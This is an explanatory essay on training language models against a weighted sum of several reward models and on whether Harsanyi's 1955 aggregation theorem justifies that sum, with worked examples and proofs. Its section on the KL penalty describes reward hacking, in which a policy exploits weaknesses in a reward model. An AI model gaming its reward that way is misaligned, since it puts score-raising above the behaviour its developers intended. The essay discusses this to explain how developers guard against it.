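# Harsanyi's theorem and the weighted sum of reward models

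## Reward models and the weighted sum that combines them

A reward model is a learned function that gives a numerical score to a language model's response to a prompt. Developers use these scores to train language models. They usually want several things from a model, such as helpful answers and refusal to assist with serious harm, so they often use several reward models, multiply each score by a weight and add the results. A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 seems to justify sums of this kind. Whether it justifies this particular sum depends on where the scores come from and how training uses them.

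### From comparisons to scores

A language model first learns to predict the next word in very large collections of text. Developers then fine-tune it on example answers written by people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, explains why developers rarely stop there. Good example answers are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there is seldom one correct answer to imitate. People often find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators therefore compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and the language model then trains against the reward model.

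The survey takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of human judgements on the output of many language models. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and the user should check a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer. Training uses only the prompt, the two responses and which one the annotator preferred.

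To get from choices to scores, developers assume a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write x for the prompt, y₁ and y₂ for two responses, and r(x, y) for the score of a response. The Bradley–Terry model then gives the probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ as

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to win. A response that leads by one point wins with a probability of about 0.73, which rises to about 0.88 for a lead of two points and more than 0.99 for a lead of five.

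Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A developer takes a pretrained language model, replaces its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjusts the parameters to maximise the sum of log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) ) over all the comparisons. This procedure infers the scores of the two South African answers from this choice and thousands of others, because the data contain only choices, not scores.

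The formula uses only the differences between scores, so only the differences are meaningful. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt to the scores leaves the fit to the data unchanged. A score of 3 is therefore informative only when compared with the score of another response to the same prompt.

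### Training a policy against the score

In the next stage the developer treats the language model as a policy, that is, as a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses to each prompt, and shifts probability toward responses with higher scores. The usual objective has two parts. The policy should maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ ).

The first term is the expected score, averaged over prompts x from the training set and responses y that the policy produces. The second is a penalty for moving away from π₀, the model before this stage of training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) over the policy's responses. It equals zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the policy gives more probability to responses that the starting model would rarely have given. The number β sets the weight of this penalty.

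The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect. Liu, Shi and Sun explain that without the penalty, the policy may drift far from the starting model and exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving its answers. Researchers call this reward hacking, and some developers also guard against it in other ways. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final reinforcement learning stage, because using them for more steps could lead to reward hacking. The documentation of Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, an open-source training tool, describes leaving out the penalty as common practice now, and the tool sets β to zero by default.

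With the penalty in place, the best policy has a simple form. Wang and colleagues recall the standard result that it multiplies each starting probability by an exponential factor:

π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ).

A higher-scoring response gains probability relative to lower-scoring ones, and it gains more when β is small. The policy does not put all its probability on the top-scoring response.

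### Several objectives and one number

Annotators usually have more than one quality in mind, so a single reward model is usually not enough. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, observe that users expect a model to be helpful, safe and honest at the same time, and that improving one of these often makes another worse. A single overall score hides such conflicts. One result, described in the survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), is that training against a unified reward tends to favour whichever part of it is easiest to raise.

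Separate reward models also let the developer ask a different question for each objective. For helpfulness, DeepSeek-AI trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses judged by another language model, and scored only the final summary shown to the user. For safety, it used 106,000 prompts with responses individually labelled "safe" or "unsafe", and scored the whole output, including the reasoning before the answer. It would be awkward to ask an annotator both questions in one comparison. With separate models, a developer who wants a more cautious system can also change a weight without collecting new judgements.

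Training still needs one number per response, because the algorithm has to know which of two responses to make more likely. The weighted sum supplies it. With n reward models r₁ to rₙ and fixed weights w₁ to wₙ, the combined reward is

R(x, y) = w₁·r₁(x, y) + … + wₙ·rₙ(x, y),

and R takes the place of r in the objective above. The technical name for this step is linear scalarization. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) gives the definition in its usual form, with weights that are never negative and that add up to one. The second condition is only a convention, since doubling every weight has the same effect as halving β. The same work also writes the objective in a second way, which follows because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages:

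E[ R ] = w₁·E[ r₁ ] + … + wₙ·E[ rₙ ].

Apart from the penalty, then, a policy's standing depends only on its average score for each objective.

An invented example shows what the weights do. A user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. Response A lists the combinations and explains in detail which gases form and under what conditions. Response B only lists the combinations and warns against them. Suppose the two reward models give the scores in the first two columns.

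| | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score | Sum with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Sum with weights 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 3 | −1 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Response B | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

The weights determine how many points on one objective make up for a point lost on the other. With equal weights, B has the higher total, but with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, A does. The two tie at a weight of 0.6, where a point of helpfulness counts one and a half times as much as a point of harmlessness, so A's two-point lead on helpfulness exactly offsets its three-point deficit on harmlessness.

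The effect on the policy depends on β. Suppose the starting model gives A and B a probability of 50% each. With β = 1, a lead of 0.5 in the combined reward raises the probability of the higher-scoring response to about 62%. With β = 0.1, the same lead raises it to more than 99%. When β is this small, a modest change in the weights can turn a system that almost always gives the short warning into one that almost always gives the detailed account.

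If the harmlessness model added ten points to both of its scores, neither winner would change, because both responses would gain equally. But if that model spread its scores twice as widely, at −2 and 4, then with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, A would total 1.5 and B 1.9, so B would win instead of A. The meaning of the weights depends on the units of the scores they multiply, which is why Liang and colleagues call the method simple but sensitive to scale.

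The weighted sum attracts most suspicion when it gives two responses the same total. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, illustrate this with a prompt from someone in a county jail who asks about common methods of escape. One response recommends destroying the building along with the people in it. The other mentions a broken window and warns that this could cause harm. Both responses are acceptably helpful and have the same total, yet only the first is dangerously harmful. The paper attributes the problem to adding raw scores. Its solution is to transform one or more of the scores before adding them, so that values below a threshold count for more and gains above it count for less. A defender of the plain sum could reply that the harmlessness model scored the first response too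 generously, and that the totals would not tie if its scores reflected how bad the advice is. The example alone is not enough to show which explanation is right.

### How common the sum is

Researchers who train models with several rewards describe adding the rewards together as the normal procedure. In *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) write that existing approaches generally sum all the reward components and train on the total, and that setting priorities through weights is common practice. Liang and colleagues call the weighted sum the "dominant practical workaround" for the fact that no single policy maximises every reward. According to *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), most studies in the field reduce their rewards to a single number, either with fixed weights or with more elaborate schemes, such as weights that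 change during training.

Nearly all of these descriptions come from papers that propose a replacement for the plain sum, so their writers have some reason to present it as standard practice. Software and model developers' reports are better evidence of what people do. A user who passes several reward functions to Hugging Face's trainer gets their sum, or a weighted sum if the user supplies weights. For the first version of its reasoning model, DeepSeek-AI summed a reward for correct answers and a reward for correct format with equal weight. It later added a third reward, the share of words in the intended language, to stop the model from mixing languages as it reasoned. The company found that this reward slightly lowered performance but kept it because it made the output easier to read. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), Kimi k1.5, another model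 from 2025, has a reward for length that enters the total with an explicit weight.

The weights tend to be round numbers. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to call software tools, and weights accuracy at 1.0, format at 0.5, length at 0.3 and structure at 0.2. One of the fixed-weight baselines in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) weights accuracy at 0.5 and conciseness and clarity at 0.25 each. Some methods rescale each reward within a group of responses before adding the rewards together.

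Much of this evidence concerns rewards computed by simple rules, such as whether an answer matches the known solution, rather than reward models that learn from human judgement. There is less evidence about learned models, but it supports the same conclusion. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) describes the typical approach as training one reward model per objective and combining them in a weighted sum. Maura-Rivero and colleagues, most of them at Google, call weighted averages of helpfulness and harmlessness scores common practice. DeepSeek-AI is a partial exception. It assigned each general prompt to either the helpfulness data or the safety data and applied only the matching reward model, so no response received both scores. The developers of the leading proprietary models have mostly not disclosed how they combine their rewards.

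Convenience could explain why adding rewards is so common, whether or not it is the right way to combine them, because a sum is easy to compute and fits algorithms that expect a single reward. Other operations also turn two scores into one, and experiments have not shown that adding is best. Liang and colleagues trained three small models on science questions with one reward for accuracy and one for format, and compared adding the rewards with multiplying them. Multiplying gave the better overall result on one model, 44.4 against 41.4 out of 100, while adding did better on the other two, by about nine points and one point.

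Wang and colleagues say there is "no obvious principle" for choosing how to combine the scores, because nobody has defined precisely what alignment to several objectives should achieve. Harsanyi's theorem looks like such a principle, since it derives a weighted sum from a few conditions on rational preference. Does the theorem give developers a reason to add their reward models' scores, or do they add them only for convenience?

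## Harsanyi's theorem and why it holds

Economists had come to doubt that social welfare is a sum of individual utilities when Harsanyi published *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* in 1955. Abram Bergson had proposed a more general function, whose form each person could choose according to their own values. Harsanyi's theorem gave a new argument for the sum. He was writing about people, but the mathematics works for any finite number of preferences over the same options.

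The component preferences are the ones that go into the sum, and the combined preference is the result. All of them rank lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. For a language model, an outcome is a prompt and a response, so a policy that gives each of two responses to a prompt half the time produces a lottery.

### The four axioms

The theorem applies to preferences that satisfy four axioms, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made the basis of expected utility theory in the 1940s. For lotteries L and M, L ≽ M means that L is at least as good as M, L ≻ M means that L is strictly better, and L ~ M means that the two are equally good. The mixture pL + (1 − p)N is the lottery that runs L with probability p and N otherwise.

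- Completeness: for any two lotteries, L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both. An evaluator who cannot rank a blunt answer against a tactful one, and does not think them equally good either, violates this axiom.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N. Someone who ranks a full answer above a summary, and a summary above a refusal, must rank the full answer above the refusal.
- Independence: L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N, for every N and every p above zero. Someone who prefers a summary to a refusal still prefers it when a coin toss decides whether the user receives that response or an error message.
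- Continuity: if L ≻ M ≻ N, then M ~ pL + (1 − p)N for some probability p. If a full answer is better than a refusal, and a refusal is better than dangerous advice, then some gamble between the full answer and the dangerous advice is exactly as good as the refusal.

A preference satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, called a vNM utility, that assigns each outcome a number so that L ≽ M exactly when the expected value of u is at least as high under L as under M. Continuity lets us measure this utility. Suppose the worst outcome, the dangerous advice, has a utility of 0 and the best, the full answer, has a utility of 1. If the refusal is exactly as good as a gamble with an 80% chance of the full answer and a 20% chance of the dangerous advice, its utility is 0.8.

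The zero point and the unit of u are arbitrary, so adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number leaves the preference unchanged. Other transformations, such as squaring, change it. Squaring the three utilities gives 0, 0.64 and 1, which keeps the outcomes in the same order. But a gamble with a 70% chance of the full answer was worse than the refusal before squaring, at 0.7 against 0.8, and is better afterward, at 0.7 against 0.64. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) notes that any increasing transformation preserves the order of outcomes, but the expected value of the new numbers ranks lotteries correctly only if the transformation is affine (a rescaling plus a constant). A function can therefore rank all individual responses correctly without being a vNM utility.

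### The theorem and a small case

Suppose that n component preferences satisfy the axioms and have vNM utilities u₁ to uₙ. Suppose that the combined preference satisfies them too and has the vNM utility u₀. Suppose finally that Pareto indifference holds: whenever every component is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the combined preference. Then there are numbers w₁ to wₙ and a constant c such that, for every lottery L,

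u₀(L) = c + w₁·u₁(L) + … + wₙ·uₙ(L),

where uᵢ(L) is the expected utility of L for component i. The converse is immediate, because two lotteries that agree on every uᵢ must also agree on the sum.

Harsanyi later described the philosophical assumptions as "almost trivial" (quoted in Mongin, 1994, *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*). A hypothetical example with two components, helpfulness and harmlessness, and four responses suggests that the assumptions are stronger than they look.

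| Response | u₁ (helpfulness) | u₂ (harmlessness) |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 |
| d | 1 | 1 |

A coin toss between a and b gives each component an expected utility of one half, and so does a coin toss between c and d. Both components are indifferent between the two tosses, so the combined preference must be too. This means that u₀(a) + u₀(b) = u₀(c) + u₀(d). If u₀(c) is zero, then u₀(d) = u₀(a) + u₀(b), which is a weighted sum with w₁ = u₀(a) and w₂ = u₀(b).

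The combined utility cannot give response d a bonus for being both helpful and harmless. Multiplying the two utilities would add such a bonus. The products for a, b, c and d are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the toss between c and d is worth one half and the toss between a and b is worth zero. Anyone who thinks this bonus is reasonable has to give up Pareto indifference or one of the axioms for the combined preference.

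Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, extend this pattern to a full proof. They write the utilities as a matrix with a row for each component and a column for each outcome. When one column is a combination of the others, as d is here, there are two lotteries that every component values equally, and Pareto indifference then fixes the combined utility of that outcome. They remove such outcomes one at a time until the remaining columns are independent. Some weighted sum of the rows then fits any preference. They note that Harsanyi's own proof contains a mistake and that later writers supplied several replacements.

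### The proof

A shorter proof needs only linear algebra. Suppose there are m outcomes. A lottery is then a list of m probabilities, and the difference between two lotteries, d = L − M, is a list of m numbers that add up to zero. All lists of m numbers that add up to zero form a linear space D, since adding two of them or multiplying one by a number gives another such list.

Every non-zero list in D is also a multiple of a difference between two lotteries. If we scale the list so that its positive entries add up to one, its negative entries add up to minus one. The positive entries then make up one lottery, and the negative entries, with their signs reversed, make up the other.

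Expected utility is linear in the probabilities. For each utility, including u₀, define

Uᵢ(d) = Σ d(x)·uᵢ(x), with the sum running over all outcomes x.

If d = L − M, then Uᵢ(d) = uᵢ(L) − uᵢ(M), so component i is indifferent between L and M exactly when Uᵢ(d) = 0. For these differences between lotteries, Pareto indifference therefore means that U₀(d) = 0 whenever U₁(d) to Uₙ(d) are all zero. Multiplying d by a number multiplies every Uᵢ(d) by the same number, so the condition holds for every d in D.

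The rest of the proof shows that a linear function is a linear combination of finitely many others if it is zero wherever they are all zero. Write T(d) for the vector (U₁(d), …, Uₙ(d)). If two lists d and e have T(d) = T(e), then U₁ to Uₙ are all zero at d − e. So U₀ is zero there as well, and U₀(d) = U₀(e). The vector T(d) therefore determines U₀(d), and the function that takes T(d) to U₀(d) is linear because T and U₀ are. The possible values of T form a subspace of n-dimensional space. A linear function on a subspace extends to the whole space, where every linear function has the form w₁t₁ + … + wₙtₙ. Hence U₀ = w₁U₁ + … + wₙUₙ.

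To return to utilities, hold one lottery M fixed and let L vary. Then

u₀(L) − u₀(M) = w₁·(u₁(L) − u₁(M)) + … + wₙ·(uₙ(L) − uₙ(M)),

and collecting the terms in M into a constant c completes the proof.

The theorem also holds when there are infinitely many outcomes. In *A note on affine aggregation*, De Meyer and Mongin (1995) prove the result for any n + 1 functions on any set, provided that the vectors of their values (u₀, u₁, …, uₙ) form a convex set, meaning a set that contains the line segment between any two of its points. Expected utilities over lotteries meet this condition because mixing two lotteries mixes their expected utilities in the same proportion.

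Pareto indifference need not hold exactly either. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) allows violations up to a bound ε and proves that this weaker condition is equivalent to the combined utility being approximately a weighted sum. When ε = 0, the condition is Harsanyi's. This matters in practice because nobody could check that a combined preference is exactly indifferent in every case where its components are.

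### What the weights can be

The assumptions so far allow a weight to be zero or negative. Pitis regards this as an advantage because, if everyone except a sociopath is indifferent, the combined preference may reasonably be the opposite of the sociopath's. But a developer who adds a harmlessness score wants a higher score to count in favour of a response, and needs a stronger condition to guarantee that. De Meyer and Mongin work out what each condition adds.

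| Condition | What it requires of the combined preference | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | It is indifferent wherever every component is indifferent | Any sign |
| Pareto weak preference | It ranks L at least as high as M wherever every component does | Some choice of weights has none negative |
| Strong Pareto | It meets the previous condition, and strictly prefers L if at least one component also does | Some choice of weights has all positive |

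Pareto preference requires the combined preference to favour L whenever every component strictly prefers L, but it sometimes places no constraint on the combined preference. Suppose one component prefers warm answers and another has exactly the opposite preference. They never both strictly prefer the same lottery, so the condition never applies, and the combined preference could rank responses by length alone. Adding Pareto indifference rules out that ranking but still does not fix the signs of the weights. If one component is indifferent to everything, Pareto preference again never applies, and the combined preference could reverse the other component's preference.

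De Meyer and Mongin show that neither failure occurs if all the components strictly rank at least one pair of lotteries in the same order. Pareto preference then gives non-negative weights that are not all zero. Reward models for language probably meet this requirement, since a clear and safe answer should score higher than a garbled and dangerous one on every objective.

The usual sufficient condition for the weights to be unique is Independent Prospects, which d'Aspremont and Mongin state in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*. It requires that for each component uᵢ there are two lotteries with different values of uᵢ but the same value of every other component. The weight on uᵢ is then the difference in u₀ between the two lotteries divided by the difference in uᵢ. Harsanyi's proof assumed this condition implicitly, and later writers showed that the weights exist without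 it.

Without it, the individual weights can lose their meaning. If u₂ is simply twice u₁, then the weights (1, 0), (0, 0.5) and (3, −1) all give the same combined utility. Two reward models that measure nearly the same thing come close to this case. A developer could then change their weights a lot, or even make one negative, with little effect on how the total ranks responses.

Even when the weights are unique, the theorem does not determine what they should be. It starts from a combined preference and shows that weights describing it exist. Any list of weights produces a combined preference that satisfies every premise, including one that gives helpfulness a thousand times the weight of harmlessness. The weights also depend on the units of the utilities, just as they do with scores. To fix the weights, Peitler and Schlag also require the combined preference to treat the components symmetrically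 and limit which other options may affect a comparison. Each utility then runs from 0 at its worst option to 1 at its best, and all the weights are equal. Symmetry is a natural requirement when the components are people, but much less so when they are helpfulness and harmlessness, which a developer may have good reason to treat unequally.

### A single profile and shared probabilities

The theorem concerns one fixed profile, meaning one list of component preferences and one combined preference. It does not determine how the weights should change if a component changes. Mongin discusses an objection that the economist Amartya Sen raised on this ground, which is that an axiomatic basis for utilitarianism should determine the weights independently of the utilities in the sum, and Harsanyi's theorem does not.

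Mongin answers it with a version of the theorem that covers all profiles at once. He considers a rule that produces a combined preference for every possible list of vNM utilities, and he requires that the ranking of two options depend only on the utilities of those two options. If there are enough options (lotteries over three outcomes suffice), the same weights then apply to every profile. This result depends on the added condition, which a developer cannot assume holds. Retraining a harmlessness model on new comparisons changes the profile, and Harsanyi's original theorem gives no reason to keep the old weights.

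d'Aspremont and Mongin bring out a further assumption behind fixed weights. When the combined ranking depends only on the components' utilities, the independence axiom is equivalent to a condition on how those utilities may vary: adding a different constant to each utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, must leave the ranking unchanged. Multiplying only one of them can change it, as doubling the harmlessness scores did in the example of the household cleaners. Fixed weights therefore make sense only if a unit of one utility has a stable meaning relative to a unit of another.

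The proof also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities, since the same list d appears in the formula for every Uᵢ. Suppose instead that two people bet ten dollars on opposite football teams and each is 80% sure of winning. Both want to bet, but no single probability makes the bet profitable on average for both. An observer who uses one probability for the result and values their gains equally therefore expects no benefit from the bet. Peitler and Schlag cite a general result of this kind by Mongin: when beliefs as well as tastes differ, the combined preference cannot in general both satisfy the Pareto condition and maximise expected utility. According to *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty*, Gilboa and colleagues avoid this problem by applying the Pareto condition only to issues on which everyone has the same beliefs. The combined utility is then a linear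 combination of the individual utilities, and the combined beliefs are an affine combination of the individual beliefs.

Pitis proposes to avoid the problem by evaluating every component with the probabilities of the system that combines them. For reward models, this solves only part of the problem. The policy fixes the probability of each response, which is the same whichever model scores it. But the scores also depend on what annotators believed would happen after the user read the response. Those who judged helpfulness may have pictured a curious student, and those who judged harmlessness may have pictured someone planning an attack. Using the policy's probabilities does not remove such differences in belief from the scores.

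### The version for reinforcement learning

Harsanyi's theorem covers all lotteries over the outcomes, but the only options in training are policies. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a version for this case. Their environment has states, actions, fixed probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and k reward functions R₁ to Rₖ, each depending only on the current state and action. For a language model, the state can be the prompt and the text so far, and the action can be the next piece of text. Jᵢ(π) is the expected total of reward i under policy π, with later rewards discounted by a constant factor.

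Skalse and Abate consider rules that use J₁, …, Jₖ to rank all policies. They ask when a single reward function R in the same environment produces the same ranking through its own expected total J. They prove (Theorem 1) that if such an R exists, then some weighted sum w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ also produces the ranking. One consequence is that most rules with strict priorities or thresholds have no equivalent single reward. A weaker requirement, that R make one particular policy the best, can be met for any stationary, deterministic policy. Skalse and Abate require the whole ranking to match because training in complex environments seldom finds the best policy, so the order of the others matters.

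The theorem uses the vNM axioms when it assumes that an expected reward represents the combined ranking. The proof uses Pareto indifference when it treats J(π) as a function of J₁(π) to Jₖ(π), so two policies with the same expected total on every reward must rank equally. The formal definition of a rule does not quite guarantee this, because a rule could take all the Jᵢ as input and still rank two policies with identical values differently. The theorem requires a rule that never does this, and all the rules discussed in the paper meet that requirement.

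Restricting the lotteries makes the result harder to prove because it leaves fewer ties for Pareto indifference to constrain. Suppose there are three outcomes, with utilities 0, 1 and 2 for a single component and 0, 1 and 4 for the combined preference. If only the three sure outcomes are available, the component is never indifferent between two of them, so Pareto indifference holds trivially even though the combined utility is not a linear function of the component's. If gambles are also available, the component is indifferent between the second outcome and an even chance of the first and third, but the combined utility is 1 for the second outcome and 2 for the gamble. This violates Pareto indifference, so the condition now rules out this combined preference.

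The theorem still holds because policies can mix their actions. Skalse and Abate describe each policy by a vector that records how often, with discounting, it takes each action in each state. Each Jᵢ is linear in this vector, just as expected utility is linear in probabilities. By their lemma, a small step from any such vector, in any direction that the environment allows, leads to the vector of another policy. So if two distant points tie on every Jᵢ, two policies whose vectors differ by a small step in the same direction also tie on every Jᵢ. Pareto indifference then implies that these policies tie on the combined objective, and by linearity the original points do too. The lemma as stated is too strong, because a policy that never takes some action lies on the boundary and cannot take that action less often. But the proof needs only one starting point away from the boundary, such as the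 vector of a policy that gives every action some probability.

The theorem is quicker to prove for a language model that gives one response to each prompt. Mixing the response probabilities of two policies in any fixed proportion, prompt by prompt, gives another policy, whose expected scores are mixed in the same proportion. The attainable set, which contains every vector of expected scores that some policy can produce, is therefore convex. It remains convex when the expected combined reward is appended to each vector, and De Meyer and Mongin's proof requires only this convexity. Because a policy cannot change which prompts arrive, the combined reward may still differ from the weighted sum by an amount that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model leaves the same amount undetermined, and it does not affect the ranking of policies. The theorem does not cover the penalty for moving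 away from the starting model, because that penalty depends on the policy's own probabilities and is not the average of a fixed reward.

The theorem doesn't rule out combining scores in other ways, such as multiplying them, as Liang and colleagues did. The average of a product can't be calculated from the averages of its factors alone. For example, one policy might give answers that are either both accurate and well formatted or neither, while another gives answers that always have exactly one of these qualities. The two policies can have the same average scores for accuracy and formatting, but the first has a higher average product. A developer who prefers the first policy rejects the premise that only the average scores on each objective matter, so the theorem gives that developer no reason to add the scores.

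## The theorem applied to objectives instead of persons

Harsanyi's theorem concerns a weighted sum of people's utilities. A developer who cites it to defend adding reward scores replaces the people with objectives.

1. For each objective, the reward model's score is a vNM utility, so its expected value ranks lotteries over responses correctly for that objective.
2. The developer's overall goal also has a vNM utility.
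3. Pareto indifference holds: if two lotteries have the same expected score on every reward model, they serve the overall goal equally well.
4. Therefore the utility of the overall goal is a weighted sum of the scores plus a constant, and the developer should train on a weighted sum.

The claim about utility in the last line is Harsanyi's theorem, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of its premises. The advice about training also assumes that the developer knows the right weights, since a sum with the wrong weights represents a different goal, and that training directly on the goal is the best way to achieve it.

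### Who has used the argument

Several writers have applied the theorem to AI systems, most of them to combine the preferences of people. Alex Mennen, in *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, asks how a "friendly AI", a powerful system that acts in humanity's interest, should combine everyone's preferences. CEV is coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that such a system should do what humanity would want on reflection. Mennen assumes that every person and the AI satisfy the vNM axioms, that the AI prefers A to B whenever every person does, and that everyone agrees on the ranking of at least one pair of options.

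He derives Pareto indifference from these assumptions. Suppose everyone is indifferent between A and B and prefers C to D. Everyone then prefers a 99% chance of A with a 1% chance of C to a 99% chance of B with a 1% chance of D, so the AI must too. This holds however small the chance of C or D is, so by continuity the AI cannot strictly prefer B to A. By the same argument with A and B swapped, it cannot strictly prefer A to B either.

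Mennen concludes that any alternative to a weighted sum can lead the AI to choose something that everyone considers worse. One commenter thought he was overselling the result, and wrote that mathematics cannot force anyone to accept the sum and that the right reply to a sceptic is "tell me which of my premises you dislike".

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) consider several principals, such as people, companies or states, who build one agent to act for them all. They find that fixed weights can fail when the principals' beliefs differ, as in the football bet. In their example, Alice is 90% sure a cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. If their robot gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 27, compared with 20 from sharing. No robot that applies fixed weights to their expected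 utilities after seeing the cake can carry out this plan. Critch and Russell prove that an efficient agent instead shifts weight over time toward the principal whose beliefs better predicted what it observed.

Pitis comes closer to a developer's situation. His components can be the preferences of several principals or the competing interests of one individual, as in his opening example of someone torn between work and play. Machine learning researchers often combine objectives without a clear justification, and he offers the axioms as a remedy, although his main result concerns objectives that discount the future at different rates. Skalse and Abate explicitly replace people with reward functions in their version of the theorem.

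### From persons to objectives

The most detailed criticism of the argument concerns the version about people. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that some options may be incomparable even for one person, in which case no utility function represents that person's preferences. They also deny that a rational agent has to maximise expected utility. Third, they object that developers often collect a different kind of preference from the kind in the theorem. If most users say they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted stories, adding up their answers may measure their immediate welfare, but it omits the legal and moral considerations that belong in an overall judgement. Finally, they argue that an AI built to maximise humanity's aggregate preferences would run against its developers' incentives and risk concentrating power.

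The political objections are much weaker when the components are objectives, because a company that weighs helpfulness against harmlessness in its own product is not planning for all of humanity. Objections from fairness are also much weaker, because nobody owes helpfulness or harmlessness a fair chance of winning. A commenter on Mennen's post illustrated the fairness problem with one person who wants the universe turned into paperclips and another who wants staples, each with a 30% chance of winning if they fight. An AI that makes neither of them worse off than fighting would have to prefer a coin toss between the two outcomes to either outcome for certain, which violates independence. Objectives also hold no beliefs, so disagreements like the one about the cake can enter only through the annotators and what they assumed about users.

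The premise about the overall goal also becomes easier to accept. A society is not a single agent, so one can doubt that it should satisfy axioms of rational choice. A developer's goal belongs to a person or an organisation that has to make decisions and wants to make them consistently. Incomparability remains a problem, since a developer may find that no relative weighting of helpfulness and serious harm seems right.

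The premise that each component has a vNM utility is harder to defend when the components are objectives instead of persons. Helpfulness, unlike a person, has no preferences, so saying that one lottery is better for helpfulness can only mean that someone who cared about nothing else would prefer it. The idea of helpfulness does not determine whether that person should prefer a moderately useful answer to an even chance of an excellent answer or a useless one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe annotators' comparisons as "goodness-of-a-kind" judgements, in which an annotator reports which response better meets a standard such as harmlessness. This may not be the response they would choose overall. If this description is right, a reward model approximates a standard, which may or may not have a vNM utility.

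Pareto indifference needs a new defence when it is applied to objectives. Among people, it expresses a kind of respect: if a choice makes no difference to anyone, nobody has grounds to complain about it. For objectives, it requires a complete list. Suppose two responses tie on helpfulness and harmlessness, but one contains an invented quotation. The developer will prefer the other, so Pareto indifference fails. Adding a reward model for factuality fixes this case but not other omissions. The philosophers Hedden and Nebel call a concept multidimensional if it depends on several underlying respects. For example, how democratic a country is depends on elections, turnout, civil liberties and the courts. The overall quality of a response is also multidimensional, and the developer has no authoritative list of its dimensions. Even a complete list is not enough if the developer also cares whether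 accuracy and good formatting occur in the same response.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish a standard of rightness from the procedure that best satisfies it under practical limits. This distinction bears on the extra step about training. A developer could accept that the goal is a weighted sum of true helpfulness and true harmlessness, but still train on something else because the available reward models are inaccurate.

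### A weaker argument for the weighted sum

Another argument, easily confused with Harsanyi's, also leads from several objectives to a weighted sum. Critch and Russell attribute its conclusion to him. A policy is Pareto-efficient if no available policy has a higher expected score on one objective without a lower one on another. The score vectors of all efficient policies form the Pareto frontier. If the set of attainable score vectors is convex, every efficient policy maximises some weighted sum of the expected scores.

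To see why, let v be the score vector of an efficient policy, and consider all the vectors that exceed v on every objective. These vectors form a convex set, and none of them is attainable, because otherwise v would not be efficient. A hyperplane, which is a line when there are two objectives, can always separate two convex sets that do not overlap. So there are weights w, not all zero, such that

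w·a ≤ w·b for every attainable a and every b that exceeds v.

No weight can be negative, because raising the corresponding coordinate of b far enough would then make w·b less than w·a. Letting b approach v gives w·a ≤ w·v for every attainable a, so v maximises the weighted sum.

Critch and Russell prove this as their Polytope Lemma. They get convexity by assuming the agent can pick a policy at random at the start and then follow it. They state the lemma as an equivalence, but the reverse direction needs every weight to be positive. If harmlessness has zero weight, a policy can maximise the sum even though another policy is equally helpful and safer.

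*A fungibility theorem*, a post by the LessWrong writer Nisan, applies the result to one person with a list of values, such as their own welfare, their family's welfare and the survival of civilisation. Nisan observes that Harsanyi's theorem assumes a utility function, and wants an argument that could persuade someone who has none. If a person's policy for life maximises no weighted sum of their values, it is inefficient, meaning that another policy would give them more of one value without less of any other. The ratio between two weights is the rate at which to trade one value for the other. In the companion *Proof of fungibility theorem*, Nisan notes that the list of values must be finite. An efficient policy may not exist, but one does if the attainable set is closed and bounded.

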